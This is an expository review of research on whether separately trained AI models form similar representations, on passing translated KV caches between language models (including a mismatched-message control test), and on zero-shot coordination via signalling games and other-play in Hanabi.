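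You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections and counted the connections that two models had in common. This overlap also increased with the size of the models after correction. The trend became weaker when they also required the lengths of the connections to agree. A shared connection with lengths d₁ and d₂ counted as

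exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the connection counts as 0.91 at the loosest setting, τ = 1, but as less than 0.0001 at the middle setting, τ = 0.01. The stricter tests therefore reject even fairly good agreement, and the results don't rule out a rough match in distances. This is important for relative representations, which depend on the sizes of similarities and not just on which items are neighbours.

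### Larger samples and finer detail

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the result also depends on the test items. A set of only 1,024 images may contain just a few vehicles besides a given red car, so a vision model and a language model will pick the same ones as its closest matches for lack of alternatives. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with up to 15 million items. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, still with k = 10. With more items, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

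The larger sample alone doesn't explain this drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score for images and text also stayed stable when k was always 1% of the sample. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, whereas these agree mainly on broad categories.

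Missing detail in captions cannot explain all of the gap between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues gave language models descriptions of up to 500 words, but the match with vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. When they compared how the models ranked the distances between images, vision and language models agreed only 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77–85%. This fits poorly with the simple idea that the models share broad categories but not finer detail, although both figures show a gap.

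*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) gives an example of detail that is hard to match. Recognising a dog in a picture is easy, but a model must also distinguish a brown dog chasing a red ball from a brown dog chasing a blue one. In a delivery order, confusing details this small could mean sending the wrong 40 chairs. However, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that agree with human judgments.

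Koepke and colleagues also ran 55 language models through the original test to see whether the trend had continued. Recent models that did better on reasoning tests no longer shared more neighbours with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes this partly to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between shared neighbours and general knowledge across 21 language models was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Mathematical ability showed no significant correlation. The overlap between images and text rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type of data. But these tests again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so they don't answer the objection about sample size.

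The same paper found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the match between images and text, while the language models' representations had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. A translator between a vision model and a language model may therefore be able to transfer only a small part of the information in either one.

Most of this criticism matters less for systems A and B, which both work with text. When Koepke and colleagues compared six language models from different families, the models' rankings of distances within a category correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models all read the same descriptions, so the result doesn't show that they would fill in unstated details the same way. A and B could have almost identical concepts of a school and a Friday and still disagree about which time zone an order refers to.

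### A common world or common data

Two models could match closely without having found the structure of the world. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is to be expected when models train on overlapping internet data. Photographs and captions also aren't independent samples of reality, because people photograph and write about the same things that interest them. Huh and colleagues' proof doesn't show whether models match because of the world's structure or because of biases their data share. A model learns how often things occur together in its data, so if people leave the same things out of their photographs and their writing, an image model and a text model will learn the same distorted frequencies. Huh and colleagues mention that AI researchers often aim for humanlike systems and choose designs that suit the available chips, which could also make models more alike.

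Philosophers have also objected that correlations alone can't settle what a representation is about (*The Concept of Representation in ML*, 2026). If a model's internal state for "depot" also appears whenever a warehouse looks like a depot, it could stand for depots or for anything that looks like one. Two models could match perfectly and still leave this question open. The paper suggests studying how systems use their representations in tasks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different types of data align but finds it unclear what they are supposed to converge on. Huh and colleagues describe this endpoint in terms of a probability distribution over events, which is a fact about the world and not a representation that a model could converge on.

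Models that don't learn from human descriptions offer some evidence that matching concepts come from a common world. Researchers at Imperial College London compared seven separately developed models that predict how atoms interact. In *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, the college reports that the models organised atoms in very similar ways despite differences in design and data. The researchers used reference items, much as Moschella and colleagues did. These models learn from physical calculations, so human language is an unlikely explanation for the match. But chemists chose which materials to include, and the models' data may overlap.

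A controlled experiment would have to vary the world and the data separately, which is possible in simulation. Researchers could build two simulated worlds with the same objects in different combinations, so that vans usually stand next to depots in one world and next to schools in the other. They could also write two programs to describe what happens, one that mostly records what objects are used for and another that mostly records their size and colour. Each model would learn from a separate set of descriptions, produced by one program in one world. The researchers would then compare how pairs of models arranged the same objects in their internal representations.

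| | Same describer | Different describers |
|---|---|---|
| Same world | the models share both influences | only the world can make them match |
| Different worlds | only the describer can make them match | neither can, so this is the baseline |

The common-world explanation would be supported if models of the same world matched well despite having different describers, and models of different worlds matched poorly despite having the same describer. The opposite result would support the common-data explanation. To avoid the objections raised against the original study, the test would need many thousands of objects, a small number of neighbours, and the correction for chance that Gröger and colleagues proposed.

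The answer makes little practical difference to A and B, because they share both a world and a great deal of human text, but it matters much more for systems with no common background. If a common world is enough to produce similar concepts, such systems could start with a short list of likely interpretations or even translate each other's embeddings without matched examples. If the match comes mostly from human data, they would have to rely on trial and error, with the overhead that Goldreich, Juba and Sudan calculated.

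## Passing internal states from one model to another

Even if two AI systems form similar concepts, one normally has to turn its internal state into text before the other can use it. Latent communication skips this step by passing internal states directly from one model to another. Copies of one model can use each other's states as they are, but models with different weights need a translator, usually a trained network. Such translators can transmit a whole question, or evidence from a document, between models from different developers. In some experiments, however, the receiver did just as well with a message about a different question, so a higher score after receiving a message doesn't prove that the models communicated.

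### Capacity and information

The methods in this section send the KV cache, which the receiver's attention layers can use just as they use their own. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the cache of Qwen3-4B into 288 groups, one for each key-value head in each layer. The full cache takes up 1,179,648 bits per token, the same as for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 entries, so a token of text carries at most about 17 bits, and the cache takes up nearly 70,000 times as much space.

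As with Hinton's exchange of weights, most of that space holds nothing new, because the sender computes the cache from the text. A question of 184 tokens contains at most about 3,100 bits, and its 27-megabyte cache identifies the same question. If the receiver has already read the question, the cache can add only what the sender's processing contributed, such as a fact from its training or an intermediate step in a calculation. For example, A's model may have learned that the school in an order has two sites, and this could affect the cache even though the order doesn't mention it. Experiments are needed to show whether a receiver can extract such information.

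### How a translator works

Chen and colleagues' translator starts from the cache that the sender builds while reading a question. The sender doesn't write anything.

The first step is to remove the position coding. Models of this type rotate each key by angles that depend on the token's position, so that attention can depend on how far apart two tokens are. Suppose the sender rotates a pair of numbers by 10 degrees per position, and the key for "depot" is (1, 0) before rotation. The sender stores it as (0, 1) at position 9 and as (−1, 0) at position 18. Rotating the keys back gives (1, 0) in both cases, so the translator doesn't have to learn a separate rule for every position. Values don't need this step because the models don't rotate them.

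Next, the translator pairs layers at similar relative depths. With layers counted from 0, receiver layer l takes its input from sender layer

a(l) = round(l × L_S / L_R)

where L_S and L_R are the numbers of layers in the sender and the receiver, and the result never goes past the sender's last layer. If the sender has 40 layers and the receiver 36, receiver layer 18 takes its input from sender layer 20.

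The translator then maps each group separately, using two small networks for each group in the receiver, one for keys and one for values. Each network takes a key or value, a list of 128 numbers, from the matching group in the sender, expands it to 2,048 numbers, and then reduces it to the length the receiver uses. With Qwen3-4B as the receiver, there are 576 networks. Each group also has a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the result, so training can reduce the influence of groups that don't help.

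Finally, the translator rotates the new keys by the receiver's own angles. The receiver can use the result as if it had read the text itself.

Training adjusts the translator and leaves both models' weights unchanged. In the first phase, both models read the same text, and the translator learns to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver computed. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the translated cache and the receiver's own. If the models split the text into different tokens, the comparison uses only the positions where both have a token ending at the same character. For instance, if one model treats "warehouse" as one token and the other splits it into "ware" and "house", the comparison uses the states at the end of the word.

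The first phase took 30,000 steps. The second took 2,000 steps on school arithmetic, algebra and science questions, and trained the translator to make the receiver more likely to write a correct solution. The receiver got both the question and the cache half the time, and only the cache otherwise.

### With and without the question

To find out how much of a cache the receiver needs, Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B send its cache to itself, without a translator. They kept only some of the cache's 288 groups and set the rest to zero. When the receiver could also read the question, it scored 88.3% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with 10 groups and 91.7% with the full cache. Ten groups picked at random did equally well (88.4%), so the receiver was probably working mainly from the question.

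When the receiver couldn't see the question, accuracy stayed low until the cache kept more than 150 groups. It reached 83.4% with 250 groups and 88.0% with all 288. Chen and colleagues therefore decided to translate every group instead of looking for a few important ones.

The table shows results for different senders with Qwen3-4B as the receiver. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and MMLU-Redux contains multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Training included tasks similar to the first two sets but not to MMLU-Redux.

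| Sender | Message | Receiver sees the question | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | yes | 82.4% | 44.2% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | text | yes | 89.4% | 63.2% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | cache | yes | 91.8% | 83.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | text | no | 28.0% | 69.4% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | cache | no | 91.4% | 81.6% | 77.1% |
| Mistral-7B | text | yes | 72.3% | 46.2% | 66.0% |
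| Mistral-7B | cache | yes | 90.4% | 79.6% | 74.5% |
| Mistral-7B | text | no | 62.2% | 34.6% | 61.5% |
| Mistral-7B | cache | no | 65.0% | 54.4% | 55.7% |

The rows where the receiver wasn't given the question are good evidence that a translated cache can carry content, because the receiver had no other way to learn what to answer. The comparison with text is much weaker, because the Qwen sender passed on only the text it had generated, when it could have forwarded the question itself in a few hundred bytes. With only the generated text, the receiver scored about 25% on MMLU-Redux, the score expected from guessing among four options.

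Mistral and Qwen come from different developers and have different tokenizers, so the last four rows are closest to the situation of A and B. The cache from Mistral outperformed text when both models saw the question. Without the question, its GSM8K score fell to 65.0%, compared with 91.4% for the cache from Qwen3-8B, and text did better than the cache on all three sets of questions unlike those in training. A translator between model families therefore seems to lose much more than one within a family, although Mistral-7B is also an older model and this was the only pair from different families.

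When the receiver could see the question, the cache did better than text on mathematics and science for all six pairs of Qwen models, but text did better on MMLU-Redux for all six. Using the cache also took less computation, because the sender didn't have to write anything. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, it took an estimated 8.0 trillion operations per question, compared with 33.9 trillion for text. This estimate leaves out the translator's computation and the transfer of the cache, which is about 27 megabytes, compared with three or four kilobytes for text.

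The receiver's score on MATH-500 rose from 44.2% to 83.4%, but it is harder to tell why. The stronger sender's knowledge may not be the main reason. When Chen and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-weight sender with one of 14 billion, the receiver did slightly worse on all six sets of questions they used. The larger sender should have helped more if its knowledge were the main source of the gain. The translator had also trained on worked solutions to similar problems, which could have improved the receiver's answers regardless of what the sender contributed.

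### Translators for many models

A translator of this kind works in one direction for one pair of models. With n models there are n(n − 1) directed pairs, so ten models need 90 translators, and an eleventh would need 20 more.

*Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (Dery, Yahav and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth with a shared space, a common format for caches that works a little like an intermediate language. Each model needs one map into the space and one out of it, so ten models need 20 maps and an eleventh needs two more. The two approaches need the same number of maps for three models, and the shared space needs fewer for more than three. Its maps mix the information from all of the sender's layers and learn how to divide it among the receiver's, so layers don't have to be paired in advance.

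Dery and colleagues gave one model the beginning of a text, translated its cache for a second model, and measured how well the second model predicted the rest. In one test, the two models had 200 million weights each and differed only in the random values those weights started with. When one of them processed the beginning itself, its uncertainty about the next token was on average equivalent to choosing among 22 equally likely tokens. With the other model's raw cache, this rose to 140. A simple linear map brought it back to 22, and the best translator brought it to 21. The models therefore could not use each other's caches without translation, but the difference between the caches was fairly simple, which fits the evidence that separately trained models organise what they know in similar ways.

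Dery and colleagues also added a fourth model to a pool of three, training its maps with only two of the existing models. The new model could then exchange caches with the third almost as well as with the two it had trained with. The shared space could even transfer a learned skill in the form of a soft prompt, a short list of numbers that steers a model towards a task. Soft prompts trained on one model worked on another after translation, though slightly less well than soft prompts trained for that model directly. Models whose weights cannot be averaged might still share some of what they learn in this way.

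All these models had only 100 to 400 million weights and shared one vocabulary. Lee and colleagues tested the approach on Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen3, which come from three developers and have three or four billion weights each. The receiver got the background to each question as a translated cache. The table gives the range of average accuracy across the six pairs of different models.

| Method | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
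|---|---|---|
| Shared space | 0% | 36% |
| Cache-to-Cache (projection only) | 12% | 50% |
| Lee and colleagues' own method | 41% | 71% |
| No translation; the receiver reads the background itself | 43% | 72% |

Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so the comparison isn't neutral. The shared space scored 0% even when Llama or Qwen translated its own cache into the space and back. Some of these questions have only two or three possible answers, so guessing would have scored higher. The receiver was therefore probably not producing valid answers. The fault could lie in the method or in how this version was trained.

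Lee and colleagues' method gives each pair of models several translators and chooses among them for every token. Translating layers near the bottom of the receiver lets errors grow as they pass through the layers above, while translating layers near the top leaves too few layers to correct the errors. In a test that translated six neighbouring layers at a time between two GPT-2 models, the error was lowest for the middle layers. The method was nearly as accurate as having the receiver read the background itself, but it needs translators for each direction between every pair of models. Lee and colleagues also ran a discussion among ten agents, but the agents alternated between only two models.

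The methods also differ in how they train the translator. Chen and colleagues first trained theirs to reproduce the receiver's cache, while Dery and colleagues got better predictions without this step. Their different goals may explain the discrepancy. A receiver that isn't given the question needs an accurate copy of it, whereas predicting the rest of a text may require only the text's general meaning.

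One result from Dery and colleagues suggests caution about all such gains. When they passed a model's cache through the shared space and back to the same model, its predictions could improve, even though no other model had contributed anything. A translator is itself a trained network, so it can improve a receiver's performance without conveying information from another model.

### The mismatched-message test

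Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, designed a test to separate these two effects. They ran the same receiver and translator on the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the receiver got the message that the sender had produced for that question. In the second, it got a message for another question from the same set. In the third, it got none. Two differences then matter:

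G = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with no message
P = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with a wrong message

G measures how much the whole system improves the receiver, and P measures how much of the receiver's accuracy depends on getting the right message. If B planned its vans just as well with another warehouse's stock report as with A's, B would not be using the report, even if it planned much better than before the systems were connected.

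Wu and colleagues applied the test to Cache-to-Cache, which Tianyu Fu and others introduced in 2025. Both models read the same question. A trained network then converts the sender's cache and merges it into the receiver's, with gates that control which layers change. Wu and colleagues used the network that Cache-to-Cache's developers released for sending caches from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge are sets of science questions.

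| Cache-to-Cache | No message | Right message | Wrong message | G | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 30.63% | 42.92% | 43.39% | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| OpenBookQA | 39.20% | 52.60% | 52.60% | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.08% | 54.52% | 54.10% | 15.44 | 0.42 |

Cache-to-Cache raised the receiver's accuracy by 12 to 15 points, but a message about another question worked just as well. When Wu and colleagues averaged the translator's output over messages from five other questions, the receiver kept 93–96% of its accuracy. A second method, LatentMAS, gained 4.86 points on ARC-Challenge, but only 0.60 points of that gain depended on the message matching the question.

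The gain must therefore come mostly from the trained network, not from what the sender computed. The receiver scored 30.63% on MMLU-Redux, only a little better than guessing. It may have been able to answer more questions than that but had trouble picking the right letter in the required format, a problem that training could correct whatever message the sender passed. Wu and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

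They were testing a rival to their own method, so it matters whether they tested it fairly. The table above uses the original developers' network, which is hard to object to. They also trained their own versions, which came within 0.44 points of the published accuracy on every test they repeated. Across four of these versions and five sets of questions, the right message was never more than 2.80 points better than a wrong one, and in 13 of 20 cases the difference could have been chance. Their results for other pairs of models are less convincing, because there are no published figures to show whether the training went well. In those pairs, the receiver usually did worse with Cache-to-Cache than with no message.

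The dense translator of Chen and colleagues hasn't been tested this way, because its code wasn't available to Wu and colleagues. Its results when the receiver doesn't have the question show that it can carry content, but not whether the sender's content explains the gains when the receiver has the question too.

### Sending a draft answer

Wu and colleagues suspected that the sender's cache from reading a question contains little that the receiver can use. In their method, Draft-KV, the sender writes a short draft answer and then sends only the keys and values for the draft's tokens. These depend on both the question and the sender's reasoning so far, whereas the cache for the question stays the same whatever the sender writes next.

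The translator is much smaller than the one for Cache-to-Cache, with about a million weights for most pairs. It covers only four of the receiver's layers, and each layer has one linear map for keys and one for values. The receiver keeps the translated draft in a separate memory instead of merging it into its own cache. Gates control how much the receiver takes from this memory. They start at zero, so an untrained translator has no effect.

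In three training stages, the receiver learned first to reproduce a hidden text from the message alone, then to answer general requests with the help of the sender's drafts, and finally to answer science questions. The last stage included a penalty if a wrong message made the correct answer much less likely than no message did. This penalty limits how far a wrong message can mislead the receiver and keeps P from being large just because wrong messages do damage.

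The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Redux, which was not part of the training. In the column "Draft as text", the receiver reads the same draft as ordinary words.

| Sender and receiver | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Draft as text | Draft-KV, right message | Draft-KV, wrong message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.45% | 75.04% | 72.05% | 78.04% | 36.40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.45% | 64.44% | 62.96% | 64.67% | 35.90% |
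| Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 30.63% | 36.36% | 39.99% | 45.01% | 34.11% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | 71.64% | 75.04% | 78.96% | 79.94% | 70.44% |

In the first row, the right message more than doubled the receiver's accuracy and a wrong one barely changed it, so the receiver was using what the sender had computed for that question. In the third row, which uses the same pair of models as the Cache-to-Cache table, a wrong message still raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. Part of the gain therefore came from the translator, but most of it depended on the right message.

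In the first row, the small receiver scored only three points higher than the sender, Qwen3-8B, which scored 75.04% on its own. The sender was instructed to end its draft with the full text of the option it had chosen, so its message usually contained an answer. Part of the three-point gain may also come from the scoring. The sender's drafts stopped at 512 tokens, and a draft that ended before its answer would probably have counted as wrong, while the receiver always had to pick an option.

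However, the receiver did more than copy. With Qwen3-1.7B as the sender, it corrected 13.8% of the sender's wrong answers on MMLU-Redux and gave a wrong answer to only 2.8% of the questions the sender got right. When it read the same drafts as text, these figures were 11.0% and 9.0%. Draft-KV's main advantage over text was that the receiver kept more of the sender's correct answers.

A receiver with half a billion weights reads text poorly, so text looks like a worse means of communication than it would with a stronger model. In the last row, where the receiver has four billion weights, Draft-KV beats text by only one point. On an easier set of science questions, text was slightly ahead for the same pair. These results cover only one pair, but they suggest that the advantage shrinks as the receiver improves. The comparison also favours Draft-KV because it had a translator trained for each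 pair, whereas the receiver read the text without extra training.

Wu and colleagues then trained a version of Draft-KV that sent the cache for the question instead of the draft. With Qwen3-1.7B as the sender, accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell from 65.07% to 43.59%, and was only 0.09 points higher with the right message than with a wrong one. The cache for the question can hold far more information than the receiver needs to identify the correct option out of four, but the useful content apparently formed only as the sender worked out an answer.

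Having the sender write a draft gives up most of the speed that makes latent communication attractive. Qwen3-8B took 11.9 seconds per question to write the draft, so Draft-KV took 12.0 seconds in total, slightly longer than sending the draft as text. Cache-to-Cache took 0.1 seconds because its sender wrote nothing.

### Models with different evidence

When both models read the same question, the receiver could often answer it without a message. Communication matters more when each model has information the other lacks, for example when one knows what is in the warehouse and the other knows where the vans are.

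Chen and colleagues tested this with three agents and questions from HotpotQA, which each require facts from two documents. Two senders each read one of the documents, along with some irrelevant ones, without seeing the question. The receiver then got the question and both translated caches. With Qwen3-8B as the senders and Qwen3-4B as the receiver, 56.0% of the answers exactly matched the correct one, compared with 23.8% when the senders forwarded their documents as text. A receiver that got all the documents directly scored 35.9%.

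The texts contained everything in the caches, so missing information can't explain the difference. The translator had trained on about 20,000 questions of this kind, but Chen and colleagues describe no such training for the text conditions. Again, larger senders didn't help, and using senders with 14 billion weights each lowered the score to 39.1%.

In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the best message depends on the information the receiver already has. Their translator, XKV, therefore reads both models' caches and compresses them into a small memory with one entry for each of the receiver's layers. XKV then retrieves a separate correction from this memory for each position in the receiver's cache. The models can differ in tokenizer, number of layers and attention head size.

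Liu and colleagues gave each model in a pair part of the evidence for a question. They tested every ordered pair of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model, including each model with itself, on five sets of questions. XKV averaged 52.4, compared with 48.9 for text, and was 6.8 times as fast. The scores combine different measures, so they aren't plain percentages. The gain varied between pairs. XKV raised the average from 56.3 to 62.7 when Qwen sent to Llama, but tied with text at 43.0 when Qwen sent to Gemma.

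Wu and colleagues added wrong messages to a similar test. They split the evidence for HotpotQA questions at random between Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The receiver got 32.3% right with only its own half, 34.6% with the sender's draft as text, and 42.5% with Draft-KV, which also beat the sender alone (35.2%). Wrong messages misled the receiver, lowering its score to 15.1%, less than half of what it got with no message.

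Receiving the right message didn't always help. With the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B as the sender, the same receiver's score dropped from 32.3% to 21.9%. The receiver would have done better to ignore the message, but nothing in the exchange indicated this.

### Access to both models

Latent communication requires access to the internals of both models, to read the sender's cache and change what the receiver's attention layers use. Training usually also requires tracing errors back through the receiver's layers. A laboratory has this access when it runs open models on its own machines, as in all of these experiments. A and B lack it because they have different owners and communicate under A2A, which hides each agent's internals from the other. Developers who offer a model only as an online service usually send customers text, not caches.

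If the owners agreed to open their systems to each other, they would still have to maintain the translator. It depends on both models' weights, so an update to either model could make it less accurate or even useless. It also depends on the form of the cache. The translators built by Chen and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues require plain keys and values for every token. Some newer models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, store something else and would need a differently designed translator.

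The models were also small by current standards, with at most 14 billion weights in the tests by Chen and colleagues and eight billion in those by Wu and colleagues. These results don't show whether text or internal states would work better between large models, because a stronger receiver can make better use of text, but a stronger sender may have more to pass on than a draft can express.

Despite its size, a cache can take less time to send than text takes to write. Sending a 27-megabyte cache over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about two seconds, while Qwen3-8B needed 12 seconds to write a draft. For an order of 40 chairs, though, system A needs to write only a line or two, which B can read without a translator.

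## Coordinating with an unfamiliar partner

Two systems can have exactly the same goal, exchange messages without error and still fail to coordinate, because several ways of acting would work equally well and each system has learned a different one. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same. Such a choice is called a convention. Agents that train together settle on conventions without ever stating them, so a partner trained separately hasn't learned them.

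### Two codes that work equally well

The philosopher David Lewis analysed the simplest case in his book *Convention* (1969). In a signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and picks a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and picks an action. Both score if the action suits the state. Suppose the warehouse opens either its front gate or its back gate each morning, and system A can send the van one bit, 0 or 1.

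| | Van reads 0 as front, 1 as back | Van reads 0 as back, 1 as front |
|---|---|---|
| A sends 0 for front, 1 for back | always the right gate | always the wrong gate |
| A sends 1 for front, 0 for back | always the wrong gate | always the right gate |

Nothing about gates or bits makes one code better than the other. If each gate is open half the time, a van that ignores the signal will still be right on half its trips, while a van with the opposite code will be wrong on all of them. The number of codes that would work perfectly also grows quickly, reaching 3,628,800 with ten gates and ten signals.

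A sender and receiver can find a code by trial and error, if each success makes both more likely to repeat what they just did. Which code they learn depends on chance events early in training. A van that has worked perfectly with one warehouse may therefore go to the wrong gate every time at another.

### Codes that networks invent

Neural networks readily invent such codes, but the signals may not mean what an observer would expect. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated a game that Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues designed a year earlier. Two networks see the same two photographs, such as one of a beaver and one of a bayonet. The sender knows which is the target and picks one of 100 symbols. The receiver sees the photographs in random order and guesses the target from the symbol. In 96 of 100 training runs, the networks learned to succeed at least 80% of the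 time.

The symbols did not seem to stand for kinds of object, such as "beaver". Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each network's internal representations of different photographs were to one another. The sender's similarities correlated with the receiver's at 0.98, but with those of the vision network that supplied their input at only 0.33. The vision network, which had learned to recognise objects, gave two photographs of avocados a similarity of 0.82, while the sender gave them −0.27. For photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity was 0.02 in the vision network and 0.94 in the sender.

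Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. The best pair of networks still found the target 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A harder version of the game was meant to force the networks to use concepts by showing them different photographs of the same two kinds of object. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, and the best pair still scored 87% on noise. When the experimenters switched which noise image was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbols therefore seem to have described how one image differed from the other, perhaps as "the brighter one".

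*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents can easily win communication games by computing a kind of fingerprint from an image's pixels. Knowing what the image shows, such as a beaver, would then do little to help a new partner understand their messages.

### One code for seven different networks

Robots or cars from different makers would need a code that works across different vision systems. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, tried to create one for seven pre-trained vision networks of different designs, six trained on the image collection ImageNet and one on another collection. They left the networks' weights unchanged and added small trainable layers for communication. The sender encoded an image as a message of 16 numbers, which the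 receiver used to pick out that image from 64 candidates.

The table shows how often the receiver was right. In the last column, all candidates were of one kind, such as 32 magpies.

| Sender and receiver | Ordinary test images | Unfamiliar kinds of object | Images of one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same vision network | 99.3% | 90.5% | 47.2% |
| Different networks, each pair trained separately | 95.3% | 62.9% | 31.0% |
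| All seven networks trained together | 96.8% | 72.2% | 34.7% |
| Guessing | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Different networks could therefore agree on a code almost as well as identical ones for the kinds of image they had trained on, but they did much worse on new kinds. Every pair performed at chance level on random noise, so these networks were not relying on the trick Bouchacourt and Baroni found. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ, but one likely factor is that a simple contrast between two images helps little in picking one out of 64.

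Networks trained as a group sent very similar messages for the same image, while senders from separately trained pairs sent less similar ones. Mahaut and colleagues tested how easily a newcomer could learn an existing code. They trained six networks together, froze their communication layers and added a seventh, so that only the newcomer could adapt. It averaged 96% accuracy as a receiver and 95% as a sender, and it learned the code in less time than all seven needed to develop one from scratch.

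Joining a single pair was less reliable, with averages of 94% and 88%. The network trained on the other image collection stayed below 40% when it joined one such pair as a sender, but reached 90% in the group of six. A code that already works for several designs may be easier for another design to learn.

All these newcomers practiced for many rounds in which they were given the correct answer, but a van arriving at an unfamiliar warehouse has to get the first delivery right without such practice.

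### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied partners who can't practise together. In their simplest example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1.0 and one is worth 0.9, and there are no labels or other features to tell the nine apart.

The usual way to train an agent for such a game is self-play, in which it practises with itself. Self-play settles at random on one of the nine levers that score 1.0, which is safe as long as the partner always makes the same choice. Two separately trained agents therefore match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 every time if both pulled the odd lever, but self-play never chooses it because a pair that trains together can score 1.0.

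*Other-play* changes the practice partner. The agent still plays with itself, but in each round the training program relabels the game at random for one of the two players. The agent looks for the strategy

π* = arg max E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the strategy, J is their expected score, and E is the average over all relabellings φ that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine 1.0 levers but has to leave the 0.9 lever where it is. An agent that always pulls the third lever now meets its partner there only one time in nine. If it pulls the odd lever with probability p and otherwise one of the nine, its expected score is

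0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is 0.11 for p = 0, 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.9 for p = 1, so training leads it to choose the odd lever.

An other-play agent paired with a self-play agent scores nothing in this game, because the two choose different levers. Hu and colleagues therefore present other-play as a rule that designers should agree on in advance, such as carmakers whose vehicles will meet in unforeseen traffic situations. The researchers prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other can't do better than to use it too. The designers still need a convention, but one convention for training their systems could replace separate conventions for every situation.

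### Hanabi with strangers

Hu and colleagues then applied other-play to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, so the highest possible score is 25. A player can use up a hint to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Three wrongly played cards end the game.

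Experienced partners learn much more from a hint than its literal content, for example by agreeing that a certain colour means "play your newest card". Shuffling the colours leaves the game unchanged, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 ways to shuffle them. Other-play gave each player its own random shuffle during training, so no particular colour could acquire a secret meaning.

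Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network size and random seed. The basic method, SAD, was the best for self-play at the time. The other three added other-play, an extra task in which the agent predicted whether each of its own cards was ready to play, or both. Testing separately trained agents together is called *cross-play*.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
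|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show that separately trained SAD agents fail with each other. In one case, an agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took this as an instruction to play its second. Card prediction alone helped more than other-play alone, probably because it made agents rely on what they knew about their cards. But Hu and a co-author had designed the card-prediction task specifically for Hanabi a year earlier, while other-play applies to any game with known symmetries.

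Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random start, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to how well it would do with people.

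Other-play prevents only the conventions that depend on a known symmetry. One agent still learned to use a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that works however the colours are shuffled. Someone also has to list the symmetries beforehand. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which tests agents in a cooking game, notes that the symmetries differ between kitchen layouts. It is hard to see how anyone could write such a list for a delivery order.

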